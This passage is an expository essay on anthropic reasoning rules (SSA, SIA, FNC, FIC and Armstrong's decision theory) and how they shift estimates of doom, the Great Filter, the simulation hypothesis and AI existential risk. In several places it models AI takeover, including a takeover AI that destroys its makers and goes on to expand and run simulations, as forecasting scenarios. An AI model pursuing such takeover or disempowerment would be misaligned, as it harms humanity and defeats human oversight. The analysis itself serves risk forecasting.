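This last step seems to be a mistake. Being here now already places you among the first 100 billion people, and 10 billion of those are important in both histories. You therefore had a 10% chance of being important whichever history is real, so learning that you are important leaves the probability of the shorter history at 5% under SIA.

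People who accept SSA still have to respond to the argument. They could suppose that the danger never ends, but that is about as bleak, since a constant risk of 15% per century makes extinction within 450 years more likely than not. Mogensen leans towards the answer that we have much less influence over the long-run future than we think, and perhaps none. One possible reason is that we live in a simulation that will soon end, in which case we cannot decide the fate of a galaxy.

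### Bostrom's three options

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become "posthuman", with technology far beyond ours.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a fraction $s$ of civilisations at our stage go on to run simulations, and each of these creates $N$ simulated people for every unsimulated person in its own past. The simulated share of all such people is then

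$$\frac{sN}{1+sN}$$

If only one civilisation in a million runs simulations but $N$ is a billion, the share is 99.9%. The first two options therefore require nearly every civilisation to die out or lose interest.

Very large values of $N$ would take only a small share of an advanced civilisation's resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could run 10²⁹ human lives per second. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. An expanding civilisation might also run simulations to learn how other civilisations are likely to behave before it meets them. Neal similarly argues that reliably predicting a person's difficult choice would probably require simulating their mind, and that the simulated person could not tell that they were not the original.

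Neal also warns against thought experiments that start from a fantastic assumption and then rely on premises it undermines. The simulation argument may have this problem, because if we live in a simulation, our physics and astronomy describe the simulated world, and the computers outside it may face quite different limits.

Thomas points out in another paper that Bostrom does not argue that we are simulated, only that one of the three options holds. Estimating the probability that we are simulated takes further assumptions. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, includes the possibility that such simulations cannot be built, and finds that the chance we live in one is below 50%, approaching 50% as the number of simulations grows without limit. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, simulated people can make up nearly everyone in only half of the cases,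 because the other half contain no simulations. If humanity began to produce such simulations itself, we would know that they can be built, and we would very probably be simulated.

### What each rule implies

SIA makes the two halves unequal. To compare the rules, suppose each of Bostrom's three options has a probability of one third: civilisations like ours typically stay small, grow without simulating people like us, or grow and create 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated person at our stage. Suppose also that a civilisation that grows contains a million other minds, quite unlike ours, for every unsimulated person at our stage.

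| Rule and reference class | Stay small | Grow, no simulations | Grow and simulate | Chance that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| SSA or FIC, people with experiences like ours | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA or FIC, all minds | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SSA or FIC, only unsimulated people up to our stage | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The second row follows Kipping's logic. In the third, simulations make our experiences 1,000 times more typical of a large civilisation, but the other minds still count heavily against any large civilisation. The 0% in the last row is true by definition, because anyone who uses that class has already assumed they are not simulated.

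Whether FNC agrees with SIA depends on what the simulators do. If they invent new people, FNC gives the same figures as SIA until exact doubles become likely. If they only replay their own history, the copies don't change the probabilities, because nobody can copy you unless you existed first, so FNC leaves each option at one third. FNC also can't be used to tell whether you are the original or a copy, because that question is about which observer you are.

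### Simulations and the late filter

These simulated people also weaken the argument that SIA places the Great Filter ahead of us. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu notes that the argument depends on the assumption that people in our apparent position live only in civilisations that have not yet expanded. An expanding civilisation could create far more such people by using a tiny part of its resources for simulations. SIA would then favour a universe in which some civilisation expands.

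Xu supposes, for illustration, that such a universe has a trillion times as many people like us per galaxy as one in which civilisations are common but always fail. All else being equal, SIA then favours it by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulations are feasible or conscious make little difference when the odds are this large. A forecaster who gave the simulations one chance in a million would still favour them by about a million to one.

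Simulations are most numerous when expanding civilisations fill nearly all the space they can reach. About one such civilisation per reachable region is enough to do this, because settling a region takes little time compared with the time civilisations take to arise. Once that condition holds, the number of other civilisations that fail barely changes the weight SIA gives a hypothesis.

The region of space in the earlier filter example shows the effect. Suppose the three possibilities in the table start out equally likely, and a civilisation that expands simulates a million civilisations at our stage.

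| Possibility | Unsimulated civilisations at our stage | Simulated ones | SIA, ignoring simulations | SIA, counting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reaches our stage and expands | 1 | 1 million | 0.05% | 50% |
| 1,000 reach our stage and one expands | 1,000 | 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 reach our stage and none expands | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.05% |

Once simulations are counted, SIA weights the first two rows alike and practically rules out the third. Xu concludes that under SIA we should believe we are in a simulation, and that SIA doesn't strongly favor or disfavor late filters in the world outside it.

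Xu claims only that this follows from SIA, not that it is true. Someone who lets SIA overrule ordinary judgement about the filter has no consistent reason not to let it do the same about simulations. Xu and Shulman prefer an approach closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which assesses actions without assigning a probability to being any particular observer. Xu also thinks FNC undermines itself here, because it relies on exact doubles being unlikely but favours universes with so many simulated people that doubles almost certainly exist.

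### Which civilisations get copied

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested several kinds of simulation in its model of expanding civilisations. In ancestor simulations, a civilisation re-creates its own past or variations on it. Historical simulations cover civilisations of all kinds, in proportion to how common each kind is in reality. A civilisation might run a fixed number of either, or a number that rises with the resources it controls. The table gives the chance that we are alone in the observable universe, assuming the balanced prior and that we see no expanding civilisations.

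| What expanding civilisations simulate | SIA | SSA, all observers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody like us | below 0.1% | 89% |
| A fixed number of either kind | below 0.1% | 89% |
| Historical simulations, in proportion to resources | below 0.1% | 85% |
| Ancestor simulations, in proportion to resources | 0.2% | 89% |

These figures barely change. The bottom row is slightly higher under SIA because a civilisation without rivals controls more space and so runs more simulations of its own past. If the reference class contains only civilisations that have not expanded, SSA gives 85% in every row, because that class excludes simulated people.

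The expansion share $f$ is a different matter. When each expanding civilisation runs a fixed number of simulations, the number of simulated people like us is proportional to the number of civilisations like ours multiplied by $f$. With a log-uniform prior on how often civilisations arise, SIA previously gave each value of $f$ a weight of $1/(fV)$. The extra factor cancels the $f$:

$$f\times\frac{1}{fV}=\frac{1}{V}$$

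The forecaster whose average for $f$ fell from about 25% to 1% can therefore return to 25%. The same holds if the number of simulations depends on resources, because the space that expanding civilisations fill depends on how often they arise, not on how many others fail.

### Survival inside a simulation, and outside it

The recovered 25% describes civilisations in the outside world, not our own chance of expanding. If we are not simulated, the simulated people have no bearing on our prospects, and the late-filter argument applies in full again. In the example with three possibilities, a civilisation that knew it was unsimulated would have about a 0.1% chance of expanding under SIA.

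If we are simulated, our future depends on the simulators. Modelling a civilisation that spreads across a galaxy would take far more computing than modelling one planet, so most simulations probably stop before that point. Under SIA, we therefore have little hope of spreading across the galaxy, whether or not we are simulated. But the end of a simulation would not count as an AI disaster, and technical evidence about AI still matters for as long as ours runs. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, then decides there is a 50% chance that our world will stop before advanced AI arrives. The chance of an AI disaster falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of surviving advanced AI falls from 80% to 40%.

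Simulators could exist even if the outside world's AI transition went badly for the people who built the AI. Something there must have lasted long enough to build the computers, but it could be an AI that had destroyed its makers. Such an AI would have the same reason as anyone else to study the civilisations it might meet. Bostrom's first option does not clearly cover this case, since the makers die out and the simulations still happen.

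The forecaster from earlier gave 40% to AI takeover with expansion as the typical outcome, 20% to expansion under the makers' direction, and 40% to outcomes without expansion. Without simulations, SIA cut both kinds of expansion to almost nothing. If both kinds of expanding civilisation simulate a million civilisations at our stage, SIA raises the probability of takeover to about 67% and that of expansion under the makers' direction to 33%. Takeover would rise to 95% if machines that had taken over ran ten times as many simulations as the makers would have, and fall to 17% if they ran a tenth as many.

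## Can the choice between the rules be settled or avoided?

The rules give sharply different answers about the doomsday argument, the late filter and whether we live in a simulation. Each rule has good arguments for it, but each also implies something most people find hard to believe. Philosophers have mostly tried to decide between the rules by testing them on simple cases where the right answer seems clear.

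### Sleeping Beauty and the sailor's child

Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. The philosopher David Lewis argued that she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. That was her estimate before the experiment, and she always knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3, because over many runs of the experiment, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

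Neal considers the case for 1/3 conclusive. If Beauty starts out 1/2 confident in heads and then learns that today is Monday, she should move to 2/3, because this waking was certain to be Monday's if the coin lands heads but had only a 1/2 chance of being Monday's if it lands tails. But the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and it would be strange for Beauty to be 2/3 confident that a fair coin is about to land heads. Bostrom avoids this by keeping her at 1/2 throughout, arguing that her reference class changes when she learns the day.

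Betting also seems to favour 1/3, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who keeps heads at 1/2 can justify taking the same bets. For example, at each waking Beauty might be offered a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. At a probability of 1/2, a single bet looks bad. But if she always accepts, she gains $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average profit of 50 cents per experiment. She can keep heads at 1/2 and still accept, because she knows she will collect twice if the coin landed tails.

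Neal gives a version of Sleeping Beauty without memory loss. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guide to ports that he has not yet read. You are his child, and you don't know which city comes first. Your chance of being born was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Your mother, who would have existed anyway, reasons in the same way. If you then find that the guide lists your city first, the probability of heads returns to 1/2, as it does under SIA when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

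SSA also gives 1/3 if the reference class includes many other people. It gives 1/2 only if the class contains nobody but the sailor's children. The example therefore counts against narrow reference classes more than against SSA in general.

### Companions who know the same things

The mother is what Neal calls a companion observer, as were the human and the early AI system who shared all their information but disagreed under SSA. Neal's main example uses the astronomer Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like Earth can form only in a narrow band of the galaxy. Suppose the band contains 1% of the galaxy's stars, and that this theory and its rival, that such planets form everywhere, are equally likely beforehand. Astronomers then find that the Sun is in the band.

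If a dozen intelligent beings lived in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true, those in the Sun would treat their discovery of humans as 100-to-1 evidence against the band theory, because that theory gives a star only a 1% chance of having such a planet. Learning that the Sun is in the band would bring them back to even odds. Neal compares this to finding a certain fish in an acidic lake. One would have to look in other lakes to learn whether the fish lives only in acidic ones.

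Humans who use SSA and count only planet-dwellers disagree. They expected to be on a planet under either theory, but their planet was certain to be in the band under the band theory and had only a 1% chance of being there under the other. They therefore favour the band theory by 100 to 1, although they know nothing that the star-dwellers do not.

| Rule and reference class | Odds on the band theory, humans | Odds on the band theory, star-dwellers |
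|---|---|---|
| SSA, own kind only | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, both kinds, a dozen beings per star | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| SSA, both kinds, trillions of beings per star | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SIA or FNC | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Counting both kinds of beings restores agreement under SSA, as it does with the human and the AI system. But humans' conclusions about planets then depend on how many beings live inside stars, which seems irrelevant.

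SSA gives odd results even without companions. In another of Neal's examples, you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people, and visitors tell you that it is the highest in the world. Before they came, you thought the world's population was equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, learning that you are one of the 100 highest people makes the smaller figure about 1,000 times as likely as the larger one.

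Brewer and colleagues accept conclusions like this, which FIC shares. They calculate that a person born in Monaco who knew nothing else about national populations could reasonably give a 3/4 chance that Monaco has more people than the United States. Their defence is again that any method misleads people who happen to get unusual data. This position is consistent, and a person who knows some geography will never be misled in this way, but nobody can look up how many people will live in the future.

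### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains about ten intelligent species and the other implies ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA favours the second theory by a trillion to one without doing any astronomy. If an experiment seemed to refute that theory, the philosopher would blame the experiment, since the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck is much greater than one in a trillion. FNC has the same problem. SSA leaves the two theories equally likely if its reference class includes all intelligent observers.

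Neal replies that it matters why one theory has more species. Suppose the universe is the same size under both theories, but one has more inhabited planets per galaxy. If the star-dwellers found an inhabited planet next to them, they would conclude by ordinary reasoning that such planets are probably common. Under SIA, humans reach the same conclusion from the existence of their own planet. This is presumptuous only if one accepts the kind of reasoning behind the doomsday argument, in which star-dwellers start out favouring theories with few planet-dwellers because they are not planet-dwellers themselves.

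FNC still gives uncomfortable results in some cases. Suppose you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy has a thousand planets like Earth, then redo the calculation with Einstein's theory and get a billion. You have not checked your work, and ordinary reasoning leaves you thinking the two figures are equally likely. FNC then makes the billion a million times as likely as the thousand. Neal answers that this example leaves out interference between civilisations, which limits how common people like us can be. Many other things could have brought us close to that limit, such as life starting more easily on each planet, so there is less reason to favour a large number of planets.

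This answer does not help when the theories predict universes of different sizes. If one predicts 10¹² galaxies and the other 10²⁴, with civilisations equally dense in both, FNC favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Companions cannot independently support this conclusion, because they would rely on the same argument about their own existence. Olum has suggested giving each theory a prior probability inversely proportional to the size it predicts, which would cancel the effect.

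Neal finds Olum's suggestion contrived but doubts that anyone has good grounds for a different prior. Natural selection may have given us reasonable expectations about everyday matters, but there was no selection pressure on our expectations about whether space is shaped like a sphere or a torus. Supporters of the small universe could also add a trillion separate universes like it to their theory, and FNC would then favor neither theory. Neal concludes that the story gives no clear reason to reject FNC or SIA.

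That leaves the objection unanswered for theories about size, and anyone who finds the trillion-to-one odds absurd for those theories must explain why the same arithmetic is sound for theories about density. But the late-filter argument relies only on the density version, because it compares how many civilisations arise in a region of fixed size. A person could consistently accept that argument and still reject the trillion-to-one odds about the size of the universe.

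### Someone with your memories, somewhere

FNC has a further problem if space is infinite, as most versions of inflation theory imply. Someone with exactly your memories would certainly exist, so FNC would stop changing any probabilities. You could not even learn from a laboratory measurement, because somewhere a person with the same memories got the same reading from faulty equipment. Bostrom sees this as a strong argument for SSA, under which your reading is probably accurate because most people's are.

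FNC can handle faulty equipment as long as the universe is too small to contain your double. In such a universe, a person with all your other memories and this particular reading is much more likely to exist if the reading is accurate than if it is wrong. Neal therefore estimates how large a universe would have to be to contain a double. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stored a single bit of information, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. The observable universe would have held only about 10⁴² observers, even if every star in it had an inhabited planet. The whole universe would therefore have to be roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion times as large as the part we can see.

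Neal's defence is to ignore infinity for now. He finds it hard to see how questions about our own neighbourhood could depend on whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast. He also doesn't see how doubles could affect what anyone observes. Even an immortal who received news from ever more distant regions would have to keep adding memories, and each addition would make a double much rarer. Infinity also causes problems far beyond anthropic reasoning. If everything happens somewhere, it is unclear why anyone should work for a good outcome here, yet people ignore this in everyday life.

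Neal calls this an interim solution and accepts that infinity may be unavoidable. The solution is awkward for FNC because it would require ignoring evidence that space is infinite, and FNC's main attraction is that it uses all the evidence. The older rules, SSA and SIA, are not clearly better off, since Armstrong points out that both break down when there are infinitely many observers. SIA also fails when the number of observers is certainly finite but its expected value is infinite, which can happen when a prior gives too much weight to enormous populations.

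### Does existing show that life is common?

Brewer and colleagues object to FNC in a finite universe too. They imagine $N$ sites where life could arise, each with a chance $\theta$ of producing life and then a chance $\phi$ that this life leads to conscious observers. If each observer has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of being Alice, then

$$P(\text{Alice exists})\approx N\theta\phi\varepsilon$$

Alice starts with log-uniform priors for $\theta$ and $\phi$. Under FNC, she multiplies these priors by the chance that she exists, which makes every value of $\theta$ from almost 0 to 1 equally likely. Without any astronomical observations, she can then be 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites, which would make it common in our galaxy.

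Under FIC, Alice also includes the chance of being the observer selected. The likelihood becomes

$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected})=\varepsilon\left(1-(1-\theta\phi)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one observer arises anywhere. Alice's existence is now evidence only against values so low that the universe would probably have contained no observers, so the 99.9% figure no longer follows.

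The figure depends heavily on the prior. If Alice pointed a telescope at one randomly chosen suitable planet and found life there, the same prior would make her 99.9% confident under any of the rules. FNC treats the Earth like that planet, while FIC treats it more like a planet that someone picked because it was inhabited. SIA and SSA disagree in the same way, and the 99.9% does not show which side is right.

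The result under FIC also depends on the reference class, which Brewer and colleagues take to be conscious observers. They say that a larger class should make no difference and that its members need not be conscious. Suppose, then, that the class also includes rocks, which greatly outnumber observers and are equally numerous however common life is. Alice's chance of being selected would be practically the same on every hypothesis, so FIC would give the same 99.9% as FNC. The table shows how strongly Alice's existence supports different values when there are a million sites, with the support for a value of 1 set to 1.

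| Chance that a site produces observers, $\theta\phi$ | FNC | FIC, conscious observers | FIC, rocks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

Brewer and colleagues could answer that a rock has no memories and so could never be the user of their professor's program. That seems reasonable, but it is a decision about who belongs in the reference class, and it would be harder to make for animals or simple AI systems. A class containing only Alice also turns FIC into FNC, so the moderate answer requires a class that is neither too small nor too full of things that would exist anyway. Brewer and colleagues describe their argument about reference classes as intuitive and leave a formal theory for later work. FIC therefore still depends on the choice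 of reference class for questions about how many observers there are.

### Are these probabilities meaningful?

Another possibility is that the dispute has no right answer. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for such cases, because the usual interpretations of probability stop giving a single result. One interpretation is long-run frequency. If experimenters repeat the Sleeping Beauty experiment, heads comes up in half of the experiments but accounts for a third of the wakings, and the definition of frequency does not settle which to count. Another is the degree of belief of a well-calibrated person, who is wrong half the time about things they consider 50% likely. But "half the time" could mean half of the occasions on which they give an estimate or half of the experiments.

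Intuition doesn't help much either, because our sense of who we are evolved in creatures that had to plan for their own futures and never faced duplication or a drug that erased their memory of a day. Betting arguments normally show that a rational person must have definite probabilities, but here the right bet depends on how much Beauty cares about what she wins at her other waking.

Some questions in this area still have right answers, since the coin did land one way or the other and humanity either will or will not last a long time. But there may be no right answer to how much a person's own place among observers should count as evidence about such facts. The sailor's child case is a difficulty for this view because it involves no copies or lost memories, and 1/3 still seems correct.

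### Choosing for everyone who decides alike

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a way to act without settling the question. An agent using ADT starts with the probability an outsider would give each possible world, then makes the choice that would have the best results if everyone whose decision is linked to the agent's made it too. Decisions are linked when some combinations of them cannot occur. Beauty's decisions at her two wakings are linked because she is in the same state of mind both times and so will choose the same way.

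Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay £$x$ for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If it did, she buys two coupons and makes a profit of $1-x$ on each, and if it landed heads, she buys one and loses $x$. If she wants the largest total profit, the expected value of buying is

$$\tfrac12\times 2(1-x)-\tfrac12\,x=1-\tfrac32\,x$$

She should therefore pay up to 67p, as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If she cares about the average profit per waking instead, the two coupons on tails count only as much as one, and the value is

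$$\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12\,x=\tfrac12-x$$

Beauty should now pay no more than 50p. The two prices match the two sides of the Sleeping Beauty debate, but here they differ because Beauty values different things in each case. She uses a probability of 1/2 for the coin in both calculations.

If Beauty averages over one other person as well as her own wakings, the most she will pay rises to 57p. With ten others it is 65p, and with a very large number it approaches 67p. SSA's answer shifts in the same way as its reference class grows. The shift is less troubling here, because it is less surprising for a decision to depend on whom Beauty cares about than for a belief about a coin to depend on the choice of reference class.

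Armstrong applies ADT to the presumptuous philosopher by imagining one such philosopher in a small universe and a trillion trillion in a large one. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, because a correct bet there pays out to all of them. A selfish one will bet at even odds, and neither has to claim to know how big the universe is.

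The doomsday argument can be restated as a choice between two coupons. The forecaster from the first doomsday example gives a 90% chance that 200 trillion humans will ever live and a 10% chance that only 200 billion will. One coupon pays £1 if the larger total is right, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event happens, which also has a 90% chance. A forecaster who wants to raise humanity's total welfare values the coupons equally. One who wants to raise average welfare values the second about 100 times as much, because it can pay out even if the population is the smaller one, where £1 raises the average much more. The second forecaster acts like someone who fears an early end, but both have the same beliefs about the future.

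ADT has its own difficulties, and Armstrong does not present it as the ideal theory of rational choice. When the linked people are not identical, they may disagree about how to divide what they gain by acting together, and ADT needs a fair way to divide it but does not supply one. Causal decision theorists, who count only what one's own choice causes, also reject the idea of choosing for copies one cannot affect. Evidential decision theorists accept it because one's own choice is good evidence of theirs. Armstrong notes that someone who combines evidential theory with SSA generally acts the same way as someone who combines causal theory with SIA. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores whether a causal theorist could follow the plan that would have looked best in advance by adopting different self-locating beliefs, including beliefs about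 future actions.

An infinite universe is less of a problem for ADT than for SIA or SSA, at least if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. But ADT is little help to someone who just wants to know how likely humanity is to survive, because it provides only the outsider's probability, the estimate one had before taking one's own existence into account.

### Late filters and the value of acting

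ADT makes the most difference to the late filter. In the earlier example, either one civilisation in a region of space reaches our stage and expands, or 1,000 reach it and one expands. SIA favours the second possibility by 1,000 to 1, which implies that our expansion is very unlikely. Suppose that people in all these civilisations reason alike, and that carelessness would reduce each civilisation's chance of expanding by a tenth.

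In the first case, the chance falls from 100% to 90%, an expected loss of 0.1 expanding civilisations. In the second, the chance falls from 0.1% to 0.09% for each of 1,000 civilisations, so the expected loss is again 0.1. Someone who values the total future therefore has equal reason to be careful in both cases. SIA's extra weight on the second case exactly offsets how little each civilisation there can achieve.

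The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the same idea to give every possible world in its model a decision weight, which measures how much a person should act as if that world were real. Let $n$ be the number of civilisations with our observations, $f$ the fraction of civilisations that expand, $v$ the volume that an expanding civilisation from Earth would control, and $s$ the share of all space that expanding civilisations eventually fill. Then

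$$\text{weight for the total}=\text{prior}\times f\,n\,v$$

$$\text{weight for the average}=\text{prior}\times\frac{f\,n\,v}{s}$$

The first formula is for total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible. The second is for average utilitarians, for whom a civilisation's influence depends on its share of everyone who exists. Both assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in civilisations that expand, and that a civilisation's influence is proportional to the space it controls.

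With a log-uniform prior on how often civilisations arise, SIA gives each value of $f$ a weight of $1/f$, which the $f$ in the first formula cancels. Under SIA, the forecaster who thought that the expansion share was equally likely to be 50% or 0.5% should become 99% confident of 0.5%. But if this forecaster is a total utilitarian, they should still give both figures equal weight when deciding what to do, so their pessimism has almost no effect on decisions about the long-term future.

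Average utilitarians differ mainly over how crowded they should assume the universe is. In the next table, the filter example gains a third possibility, in which 100 of the 1,000 civilisations expand. All three possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and every expanding civilisation ends up the same size.

| Possibility | Probability under SIA | Decision weight, total | Decision weight, average |
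|---|---|---|---|
| One reaches our stage and expands | 0.05% | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 reach our stage and one expands | 50% | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 reach our stage and 100 expand | 50% | 98% | 33% |

A total utilitarian considers 100 expanding civilisations 100 times as important as one, but for an average utilitarian, a good decision improves the average by the same amount whether one civilisation or 100 carry it out.

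The full model shows the same contrast. Using its balanced prior, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds that total utilitarians should put a weight of 0.2% on our being alone in the observable universe, while average utilitarians should put 89% on it. Individual histories also show the change in $f$. In the simulated history that best fitted our observations under SIA, 2.5% of civilisations at our stage expanded, compared with about 90% in one that a total utilitarian should treat as especially important.

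What happens when civilisations meet can change these weights. If they would fight over all the space within reach, much of the value in a crowded universe would be lost, so if conflict is likely enough, total utilitarians should act as if nobody else will expand. If they would trade on very good terms, average utilitarians should act as if there are many others, because trade lets one civilisation influence how the rest use their resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this matters mainly for the design of advanced AI, which could permanently determine how a civilisation from Earth treats the others it meets.

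The cancellation works only for choices whose value depends on expansion. Suppose a different project would help a billion people now alive in each civilisation at our stage. It would help a billion people if the filter is early and there is one such civilisation, but a trillion if the filter is late and there are 1,000, so the second possibility matters 1,000 times as much for this project. If an expanding civilisation would contain 10²⁰ people, preventing the carelessness is worth 10¹⁹ future people in both cases. That is 10 billion times as many people as the other project helps if the filter is early, but only 10 million times as many if it is late. Someone who counts each far-future life as a billionth of a present one should therefore work on preventing the carelessness if the filter is early, and help people now if it is late.

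## Which parts of an AI risk estimate depend on the rule?

Every anthropic rule needs an ordinary estimate to start from. For AI, people usually call this estimate "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate it. Each forecaster makes a personal judgement about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment), how well governments can respond and what might go wrong.

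### How people arrive at a figure

Some forecasters split the judgement into steps. The philosophers Carlsmith and Dung each set out a series of premises that together imply disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They describe four ways: AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard (technical plateau), humanity bans it (cultural plateau), its goals keep it from destroying us (alignment), or we reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is a product:

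$$P(\text{doom})=P(\bar T)\,P(\bar C\mid\bar T)\,P(\bar A\mid\bar T,\bar C)\,P(\bar O\mid\bar T,\bar C,\bar A)$$

Here $\bar T$ means that the technical plateau does not happen, and the other letters work the same way. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. An "alignment fan" who gives the four safeguards chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% estimates the risk at 21.6%. With a 90% chance for every safeguard the risk is 0.01%, and with 10% it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures unreasonably confident and think the risk is at least 5%.

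Other figures come from surveys. Katja Grace, who argued that SIA puts the filter ahead of us, also led a large survey of AI researchers. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

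Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers wild guesses. The estimates also often differ in time frame and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction, with no time limit, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Headline figures may not represent the field, either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), partly because a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

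The survival-story calculation makes no anthropic adjustment. Cappelen and colleagues mention the Great Filter only in a footnote, as something their analysis of AI might help explain. The survey question doesn't ask for an adjustment either, so it's unclear whether any of the researchers made one.

### What happens after the disaster

To apply SIA to these figures, we need to know how much of the risk comes from machines that would go on to expand through space. Let $f$ be the chance that a civilisation from Earth expands, $a$ the share of those expansions that follow an AI takeover, and $b$ the share of futures without expansion that end in an AI disaster. The disasters counted in $b$ are extinctions and takeovers that never leave home. The total risk is then

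$$P(\text{disaster})=fa+(1-f)b$$

Suppose the 1/*f* rule lowers $f$ from 25% to 1%, as in the earlier example, and doesn't change $a$ or $b$. A forecaster who mainly fears takeover might set $a$ at 60% and $b$ at 20%, in which case the total falls from 30% to about 20%. One who mainly fears extinction might set $a$ at 20% and $b$ at 50%, and the total then rises from about 43% to 50%. SIA lowers the estimate if futures with expansion are more dangerous than those without it, and raises the estimate if they are safer.

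The total can never move past $b$. If $f$ were one in a billion instead of 1%, the two estimates would still be about 20% and 50%. So once $f$ is small, arguments about how many failed civilisations there might be hardly affect the risk of disaster, although they change the chance of expansion enormously.

We can't work out $a$ or $b$ from a published p(doom). For several of the figures above, the next table therefore shows the lowest and highest results that SIA could give if $f$ falls from 25% to 1%.

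| Estimate | Before SIA | After, if as much of the risk as possible is takeover with expansion | After, if none of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher | 5% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Every safeguard at 50% | 6.25% | 0.25% | 8.25% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% |
| Every safeguard at 10% | 66% | 55% | 87% |

Forecasters could narrow these ranges by estimating each part separately, but they rarely do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four different components and reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them. In Kauk's study, 88% of the language models' answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause, and almost none gave malicious use. This suggests disasters that machines could survive, but the models' answers about the cause are no more independent than their answers about the total risk.

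People can also easily apply the adjustment to the wrong risk. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* discusses a chain of 11 claims, any one of which would be a reason not to expect doom, and first estimates the chance of doom at about 37.5%. One of the claims is that AI won't try to conquer the universe, but an AI that didn't try could still kill everyone on Earth. Someone who accepted SIA might think an attempt to conquer the universe was 25 times less likely, but it would be a mistake to divide the whole estimate by 25, which would cut it to 1.5%.

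### When the parts move together

The formula kept $a$ and $b$ fixed, but whatever makes expansion rare may also change how dangerous AI is. Suppose $f$ is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, so SIA again lowers its expected value from about 25% to 1%, and $a$ is 60% in both cases. If expansion is rare because civilisations tend to destroy themselves, $b$ might be 10% when $f$ is 50% and 30% when $f$ is 0.5%. SIA then lowers the total risk only from 33% to 30%, whereas keeping $b$ at its average would have lowered it to 24%.

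Expansion might instead be rare because the stars are too far away. A civilisation that never expands has probably met with disaster if travel is easy, but it may have stayed at home if travel is hard. If $b$ is 30% when $f$ is 50%, and 10% when $f$ is 0.5%, SIA lowers the total from 28% to 11%. A forecaster therefore needs a view about why expansion might be rare before using the short formula.

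### The same forecasts under each rule

SSA also needs population figures. The next table uses those from the earlier comparison of humans and machine minds, with ten times as many human births under quiet survival as under extinction. The table counts only observers from Earth for SSA and FIC, and it treats every disaster without expansion as an extinction.

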